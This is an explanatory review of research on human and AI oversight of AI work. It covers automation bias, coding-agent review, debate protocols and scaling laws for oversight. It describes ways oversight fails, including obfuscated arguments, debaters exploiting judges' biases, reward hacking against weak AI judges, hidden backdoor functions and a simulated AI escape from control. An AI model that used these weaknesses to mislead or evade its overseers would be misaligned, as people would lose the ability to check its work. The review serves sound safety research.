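Even with a good pass mark, the test would show only that someone can judge the work. An engineer could pass it and still approve changes without reading them. The test may also fail people who oversee well with the right tools, such as a mathematician who couldn't reconstruct a long proof but has run it through a reliable proof checker. Bodkin and colleagues propose a version closer to actual decisions, in which independent auditors question staff about particular work the staff have accepted.

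### Control and blame

Much of the debate about whether the human or the AI is really deciding began with weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the term has since spread to other kinds of AI but still has no agreed definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control, since a person in the loop may only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons, changing its behaviour when either changes. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow in most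 of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The tracing condition requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood it and their own responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. An aircraft's collision avoidance system could satisfy both, because engineers and regulators worked out in advance what it should do. Approvals don't guarantee that the conditions are met either, since an AI could fail both while its overseer clicks through hundreds of approvals a day. The account also allows the reasons a system tracks to be those of its designers or of legislators rather than its user, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals.

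Tracing should lead to whoever could have prevented the harm, but blame often lands on whoever touched the system last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the moral crumple zone in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but in a moral crumple zone a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. An engineer with 33 seconds to review each change could easily be blamed in this way. If a role makes real checking impossible, Lin and colleagues would instead hold its designers responsible.

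Green (2021), a scholar of technology policy, found the same problem in law after examining 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that the evidence suggests people can't do what most of these policies ask. Officials can still point to the human overseer when they adopt a flawed algorithm, which gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid answering for the harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which is that people using AI agents have to judge whether each step is accurate and safe while also trying to get their own work done.

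Before using an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The agency could not cite its reviewers as a safeguard merely because they sign each decision. It would need evidence such as their correction rate, measured on its own cases and at their actual working speed.

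## Do AI suggestions help people catch AI mistakes?

AI suggestions make people more accurate on many tasks, mostly because people adopt the correct ones. They help much less with catching the AI's mistakes. In the largest study so far, people corrected fewer of those mistakes with AI help than without it. Showing people the evidence an AI has gathered, without its verdict, looks more promising, but it has worked in only one set of experiments.

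Most of the evidence comes from three linked studies that Rishub Jain helped to lead. They tested for complementarity, where people and AI together judge better than either does alone. This is possible only if people and AI make different mistakes. Someone must also be able to tell whose answer to use, or to design AI help that leaves people's own judgment intact.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

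In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking. Trained fact-checkers labelled 1,918 sentences, which Google's Gemini model had written for real users, as accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker then judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and treated the share of usable runs that agreed on it as the AI's confidence.

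The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers without AI help were right on 75.1% individually and on 80.6% when several voted. The researchers then tried routing, or choosing for each case whether to use the AI's answer or the people's. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the people's vote. Accuracy rose to 89.3%. Only 280 sentences went to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

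If a share r of cases goes to people, and their accuracy on those cases is H while the AI's is A, routing beats the AI alone by

r × (H − A).

Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. So people have to be better than the AI at the cases it is unsure of.

Routing also saves a lot of human time, since people reviewed only about a seventh of the sentences. This is a one-off gain unless the AI keeps getting more confident in its answers. By Naito's formula, AI throughput growing 4.6-fold a year would cancel the gain in about fifteen months. Routing also leaves the other six-sevenths of the sentences to the AI. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so more than half of its errors never reached a reviewer. Even perfect reviewers would have raised total accuracy only to about 93.5%.

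In a second round, Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of help from the AI checker, each with about 70 people. People without help were right on 67.3% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3%. This was the only version that did significantly better than no help. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

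Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 45%, estimated from the overall accuracy of 69.8%. The screen displayed warnings in several places that the AI might be mistaken. In a separate test, people still relied too much on the AI's verdict even when the researchers offered to double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right.

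The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, took a vote, and combined the result with the AI's confident verdicts. Accuracy reached 91.3%, the best result in any of the three studies. This figure may be slightly too high, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and the researchers had chosen the 62% threshold on the same sentences. In a third round, unaided individuals had improved to 82.7% on the full set, probably through practice. Showing people the evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it.

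### When the AI is ahead almost everywhere

Fact-checking may have been a favourable case, because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks. Their 1,886 items, drawn from nine sources, covered specialist knowledge, factual questions, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and more than 420 crowd workers also answered the items. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI was nearly perfect and tested routing on 952 of the remaining items.

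The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from luck. The researchers estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so there was little to gain from human input. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People had something to contribute on those tasks, because they tended to notice social manipulation and signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

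Xu and colleagues also gave people help on the items where the AI was least confident. Unlike in the fact-checking study, unaided people did worse than the AI on these items, so handing the items to people without help would have lowered accuracy. People's accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The AI alone scored 37.7%, which is less than one item lower. People improved by 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller improvement could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from adopting correct suggestions.

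The participants were lay people working with one small model, and experts might do better on the science questions. The items also came from public datasets, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

### Higher accuracy, fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for both people and AI, which leaves more room for each to correct the other. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including biased answers, deceptive AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Choosing the correct judgment whenever either the group or Claude had made one would have raised this to 78.0%.

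There was room for improvement because people and models made partly different mistakes. The researchers measured the overlap with a correlation that is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so on these tasks a person was a more useful check on an AI than a second AI of similar accuracy.

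None of the routing rules turned this into a reliable gain. The rules were tested on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when the best rule for each combination was picked using its test results, the average was 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the AI was better. This was partly because confidence was only a rough guide to which answers were right. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time. For agreement among the human raters, the figure was 64%.

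Help from the AI made people's mistakes more like the AI's. The correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the list of candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the pre-filled subtasks. The confirmation rate rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, so overall accuracy changed little. It went from 62.5% to 61.7% with the list and to 64.5% with the pre-filled answers. Raters also became worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Unaided groups judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for groups with the two kinds of help.

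A lower correction rate also reduces how much any selector could gain by choosing between a person's answer and Sonnet's. With the list, people would be right and Sonnet wrong on about 7% of items, down from 12.7%, so a perfect selector would reach roughly 72% accuracy instead of 78%.

These comparisons are observational, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused the differences. On two of the datasets, the models giving help could not search the web, but the models they were compared with could. This difference may have led to poor advice and so explain some of the fall on those datasets, but it can't explain the result for the agents' plans.

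The table lists the five kinds of help. The first three rows cover only cases where the AI had low confidence, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable with those in the last two.

| Help people received | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8 points | +2.5 points, possibly chance |
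| The same, with reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +15 points | About −16 points |
| Two likeliest answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17 points | +5 points, possibly chance |
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7 points | −16 points |
| Pre-filled parts of the task (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14 points |

None of the five kinds of help clearly made people better at catching the AI's errors. But help that makes people worse at this can still look better as the AI improves. For example, the list of candidate answers made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If both effects stayed the same size, the list would lower people's overall accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 69% of the time and raise it with a more accurate one. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the list would raise people's accuracy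 by about 6 percentage points.

### Why suggestions mislead people

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues found that people anchored on the AI's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when it was right. Order can't be the whole explanation, because raters in Shi and colleagues' study usually missed the correct alternative even when the list was shuffled.

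On tedious tasks, some people in the study by Xu and colleagues used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut and skipped the careful reading that would have revealed the mistake. Pre-filled answers make this even easier, because a person can finish the task without working out an answer.

Splitting a task into parts can also leave out the question the overseer was supposed to answer. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break up conversations that might contain deception, it divided them by subject. A conversation about gardening became a set of questions about gardening, and none of them was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Splitting the task did not improve results on any of the three deception datasets, although it seemed to help with long documents and factual questions.

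People followed bad advice from machines long before chatbots. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera in which clinicians were 26% more likely to reach a wrong judgment when the software advising them was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people using automated systems also overlook problems the system fails to flag. An overseer might therefore check each of an AI's warnings carefully and still miss a fault the AI didn't flag.

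### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The tool might ask for their own answer first, or make them give reasons for accepting the AI's answer. This demands more of people than an explanation, which they can skim. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier tests and concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make isolated decisions.

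Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes a 373-person test on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and warns that doctors can tire of repeated alerts.

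Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested designs closer to the work of overseeing an agent. They gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

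The paper's summary recommends the assumptions exercise as the best way to reduce over-reliance. People who did that exercise accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes to the plan, but no group differed significantly from the people who did no exercise. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants found lower accuracy with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise, but it also reversed which tasks were harder, so it may contain a coding error. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, though it had no clear effect on their accuracy. These results are weak support for forced reasoning and another sign that people are poor judges of which tools help them.

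Asking people to judge first has a stronger rationale, since it preserves a judgment the AI hasn't influenced. An organisation can compare the two answers and look closely where they differ. But the person still has to do the whole task, so review takes at least as long as it would without AI, and h in the equation for review time doesn't fall. Judging first therefore doesn't increase the amount of oversight. It may improve the quality, but extra time doesn't guarantee this. Shi and colleagues found that much longer completion times did not consistently make raters more accurate.

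Giving people evidence without a verdict could work better on both counts when checking is easier than working out the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a reader can check a factual claim in seconds against a quotation from a reliable source, even if finding the quotation took an hour, but checking a summary of the AI's reasoning might take as long as solving the original problem.

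The records of AI agents' work may contain plenty of evidence that would help overseers catch mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an analysis of 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A tool could show an overseer such contradictions and let them decide what they meant. However, an AI did the analysis, and contradictions are easier to find when you already know that a run failed.

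### What people miss when they oversee coding agents

The study of 36 people that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Each participant used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed an automated check on two, and contained a silent defect that the check didn't detect on the other two. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functionality.

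Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did not fix the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more checking than was required in 65 of the 71 cases, but they tested something specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases and recognised it in 30.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask how this particular program might fail. Some participants left this to the agent too, asking it to check its own code or write the tests.

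After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks seemed better targeted. Seeing a visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This result is tentative because only six people were in the second situation. Detection rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for other work. Real projects are also larger, with higher stakes for their developers.

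Interviews with experienced developers suggest similar habits. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched agents as they worked and often judged the result by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. When an agent fixed a problem, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else. One piece of work can therefore need several reviews, which raises h.

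In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Still, 11 preferred to check in only at important milestones. A tool for these users would have to interrupt them at the right moments, which is again the problem of routing.

### From AI critics to AI reviewers

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work and reports them to a person. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, did this for code. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. The three later studies ran into the same difficulty. Once the AI is the better judge, it is hard for a person to add anything by working through its suggestions.

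AI companies have since made such critics a routine part of writing software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer that OpenAI built because its agents were producing more code than people could check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the tool reviews every proposed change inside the company and that 80% of reactions to it are positive, but warned that developers might rely on it too much. Positive reactions show that developers liked its comments, but they don't show which faults the developers and the tool both missed.

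OpenAI then let an AI give permission as well as advice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, introduced a second agent that approves or blocks actions that would take a coding agent outside its restricted workspace. Users previously had to approve these actions themselves or give the coding agent full access. OpenAI reports that sessions now stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. This system openly delegates decisions to an AI instead of trying to improve the person's judgment, which frees the person to do something else.

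Whether that is a good trade depends on how well AI reviewers find faults. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes to public software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. It found 64.2% of the bugs that the original human reviewers had missed. An AI reviewer can therefore add to human review, though it still misses many bugs.

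It did worse on private company code, where the agents' success rate fell by as much as 25.5 points, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Finding bugs in a change known to be faulty is also easier than searching a whole codebase. *PROBE* (2026) tested ten models on whole-codebase searches, and the best configuration found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. At most 8.1% of the agents' reports matched one of those bugs, so a maintainer would read at least twelve reports for each match. Some of the other reports described real bugs, but mostly ones that maintainers had not chosen to fix.

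AI comments seem to help human reviewers less than one would expect from the bug-finding scores. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who saw AI-written reviews looked where the AI pointed and found more of the minor problems, but not more of the serious ones. They also saved no time and were no more confident. In a separate study of 4,335 proposed changes at a company, developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but changes took longer on average to complete. On this evidence, AI comments neither reduce h nor improve people's judgment of the most important faults.

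AI review without the person may be more likely to produce a scaling gain. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the share of bugs that the best model missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1% between February and July 2026. At that pace, that share would fall about 4.4-fold in a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents, so the number of missed bugs would stay roughly level as the amount of code grew. But five months is a short record, and the remaining bugs may be the hardest. People would still have to check whether the trend had continued, because the test depends on bugs that people have confirmed. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build a similar test from their own code and repeat it as the models change.

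## Can a short human check settle a long AI argument?

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Someone looking for two numbers that multiply to 8,633 may have to try 24 primes to find one that divides it. Checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes a single multiplication, and would take no more if a supercomputer had spent a year finding it. If all review worked like this, people could keep judging AI work themselves however fast the AI became.

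Much of what overseers need to know is harder to confirm. No single example can show that a number has no factors, or that a program has no bugs. But one counterexample refutes either claim, so an AI could search for one and a person could check what it found. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided. It is the best hope for continuing to reduce h, the human minutes each decision takes, while people still do the judging.

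### Splitting up the work

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person takes a question too big to answer alone, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design, and breaks it into smaller questions. Copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then trains on the results until it can produce similar answers directly. Its copies can now handle harder subquestions, so the person can take on a harder question, and the cycle repeats.

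To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines answers, which is easier to learn than the whole task. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small computational problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A fixed algorithm did the splitting instead of people, so the tests didn't show whether people can split real problems this way. The trained AI also doesn't have to follow the steps the person used, so an overseer can't expect to find a record of subquestions behind each answer.

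The person also has to trust the answers that come back. Suppose a question breaks down into 1,000 smaller ones, each answer has a 99.9% chance of being right, and any error spoils the result. The chance of a correct final answer is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Someone has to look for the errors, and in debate a second AI does this.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of debate in which two AIs take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one AI's win is the other's loss. The judge may not need to match the AIs' skill, just as an amateur who couldn't choose a good move in the board game Go can still count the score after two strong players have finished. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than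 to refute.

Suppose one AI, the proposer, has added up 1,000 charges and refunds on a customer's account, and a second AI, the critic, disputes the total. The proposer added the refund at entry 700 instead of subtracting it. An overseer who spent 20 seconds on each entry would need more than five and a half hours to check them all. In a debate, the proposer states the balance halfway through, after entry 500. The critic agrees with that figure, so the mistake must come later, and the proposer then states the balance halfway through the remaining entries.

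| Round | Balance the proposer states | Critic's reply | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After entry 500 | Agrees | 501 to 1,000 |
| 2 | After entry 750 | Disputes | 501 to 750 |
| 3 | After entry 625 | Agrees | 626 to 750 |
| 4 | After entry 687 | Agrees | 688 to 750 |
| 5 | After entry 718 | Disputes | 688 to 718 |
| 6 | After entry 702 | Disputes | 688 to 702 |
| 7 | After entry 694 | Agrees | 695 to 702 |
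| 8 | After entry 698 | Agrees | 699 to 702 |
| 9 | After entry 700 | Disputes | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | After entry 699 | Agrees | 700 |

The two AIs now agree on the balance before entry 700 but not after it. The overseer checks that one entry, a refund, sees that the proposer added it, and rules for the critic. An account with a million entries would take 20 rounds and still leave the overseer only one entry to check.

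The procedure also protects a correct total, because a critic that disputes one has to trace its false claim down to an entry where the proposer's arithmetic is right, and loses there. But if the critic raises no objection, the overseer checks nothing, so an error is caught only if the critic can find it and has a reason to report it.

Irving and colleagues also describe a harder case, a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The AIs might narrow their disagreement to whether one line follows from three others, which the judge could decide without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy. The judge would make a real decision about that line, but with much less understanding than Lin and colleagues want every overseer to keep.

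### How much human judgment is enough?

The original theory allowed the AIs unlimited computing power, so an honest AI might have needed an impossible amount of it to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They proved that a fixed number of human judgments can be enough to verify a computation of any length, as long as the number of steps doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. The honest AI needs little more computing power than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited power. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step, the critic names one it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A human rater checking an AI-drafted contract would see a few sentences, whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

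Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much the judge has to read. For a computation made of N simple logical operations, it is at most

log₂ N + 3 bits.

With about 1,000 operations, the judge reads ten bits to learn which operation the critic disputes, and three more for that operation's two inputs and output. With a million operations, the judge would read 23 bits in total.

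Anyone can check a logical operation, but human judgments are messier, and the 2023 theorems cover them only under strong assumptions. The proposer must be able to write out its reasoning in a form that people could check in full, given enough time. Both AIs must also accurately predict how people would judge each step.

When people disagree, the number of human judgments needed is still fixed, but it can be enormous. One example in the 2023 paper is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the critic objects, human raters vote, and the proposer wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters. How close it must be depends on K, a measure of how far the final conclusion can shift when the judgments behind it shift slightly. With K = 1, the published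 protocol requires a match to within a sixth of a percentage point, which takes about 20 million judgments. A practical version could presumably accept less precision, but it would still be more like an opinion poll than a quick check of a single entry.

Consistent human mistakes are a worse problem, because more votes don't remove them. Suppose people judge 99% of small steps correctly. A sound argument of 1,000 steps would then contain about ten steps that people wrongly reject, and a dishonest critic has to find only one of them. An overseer therefore needs to be reliable on the steps an opponent would pick, which may be much harder than being reliable on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some set of questions.

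### Faults that nobody can locate

The halving procedure works only if the critic can tell which half contains the fault. A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long has factors, but it doesn't find them, and finding them may be impossible in practice. A dishonest proposer could claim that such a number has no factors and split the claim into ten: none in the first tenth of the range, none in the second, and so on. The critic would know the overall claim is false but couldn't say which part to dispute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

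*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by changing the critic's job. One AI, the prover, still divides its claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true and doesn't have to find the fault. The prover then chooses a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat this on the chosen part until they reach something a person can judge. At each level, the prover is rewarded only if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error.

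Suppose a claim has ten parts, exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true, which is enough to reject the whole claim. To gain much, the prover would have to name a part where that estimate is badly wrong. It can only guess, and the part it picks is probably true, so the estimate is likely to be off by only ten points. If the prover hides the fault again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point.

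The protocol also rejects some correct arguments because their conclusions are too sensitive to small errors in their parts. The measure of this sensitivity is ρ, an upper limit on how much a small chance of error in each part can multiply in the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug favour it, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because the ten small risks can add up.

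For an argument with d levels, the AIs need on the order of ρ^d debates before training gets a useful signal. Ignoring constants, an argument of 1,000 steps arranged as three levels of ten needs 64 debates if ρ is 4 at every level. If ρ is 10, it needs 1,000, which is no better than if the critic challenged parts at random.

The guarantee also applies only on average. Over many debates the rewards favour correct answers, but the person judging one debate may be unable to tell which AI was right. So the protocol can help train a more truthful AI without settling any particular argument. The paper itself illustrates how hard long arguments are to check. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem, which three of its authors found and corrected.

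### Debates in front of people

The theory assumes that people judge small steps well. In experiments, human judges have mostly weighed a short exchange as a whole, which is a looser test.

The largest recent test is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The judges chose between two statements about little-known science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, so hearing the other side seems to have mattered.

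That is encouraging, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People also did somewhat better on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but that improvement could be due to chance.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed written explanations from human judges. It reports that when one debater used an argument aimed at a common bias, judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 trials (62%). Some ways of reasoning were associated with higher accuracy, but none protected judges from the bias.

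Carro and colleagues review earlier results in which debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. When judges had all the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat simply asking the judges for the answer. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the evidence debaters reveal. Jain and colleagues found something similar in fact-checking, where people did best when they saw an AI's search results and quotations without its verdict.

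It might help to drop the contest between the AIs. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion requires a capable judge, and proposes that AIs work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points the judge can verify. This keeps the most useful part of the account example, where the overseer had to check only one refund.

### Debates in front of weaker AIs

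In many recent experiments, a weaker AI judge stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI. Results vary a lot between models. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A stronger model answered coding or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better with debate than when it heard only the first model defend its answer, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked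 the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking when a critic took part. With only five pairings, this pattern is plausible but not established.

In the successful cases, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, which raised their correction rate, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. In the study by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, raters who saw AI suggestions had lower correction rates than unaided raters. A single critique gave the judges nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. If that holds for people, overseers could skip most of the debate and read one good objection. They would still have to test it, and a person in a hurry might stop checking, as the two weaker judges did.

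Debate may matter more during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the judge increasingly approved wrong answers, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level through much more training. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half the gap. The researchers had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise soon won almost every debate. They warn that the limit also prevents critics from properly explaining some real faults.

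None of these methods is close to dependable when the gap in ability is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to oversee an opponent. They rated ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability:

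| Oversight game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Detecting hidden functions planted in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape control | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, in a chain where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain fails if any step fails, so five steps that each worked 90% of the time, independently, would all work only 59% of the time. Success rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

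In these debate results, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But people don't become more capable with each new generation of models. If the first overseer in the chain is human, either the capability gap between that person and the AI they oversee widens, or people have to rely on more AI overseers between themselves and the final system.

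### Proofs that a computer can check

Prover–estimator debate is poorly suited to arguments in which every step must hold, but an ordinary computer can check such arguments if the steps are formal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

A proof checker such as Lean tests each line of a proof against fixed logical rules. Nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it, provided the checker works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote one of the theorems from their 2023 debate paper in Lean, with somewhat different constants, and they tell readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt.

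The same approach can show that software has a stated property. This used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

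People still have to decide whether the proved property is the one they want. Suppose an AI proves that a billing program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it does one thing at a time. That would be a strong guarantee, since ordinary testing could hardly cover every such input. But it wouldn't cover larger inputs or times when the program does several things at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. If the specification requires the program to return the sum of every amount on the account, an AI could prove that it does, even though the program would add refunds to customers' bills instead of subtracting them.

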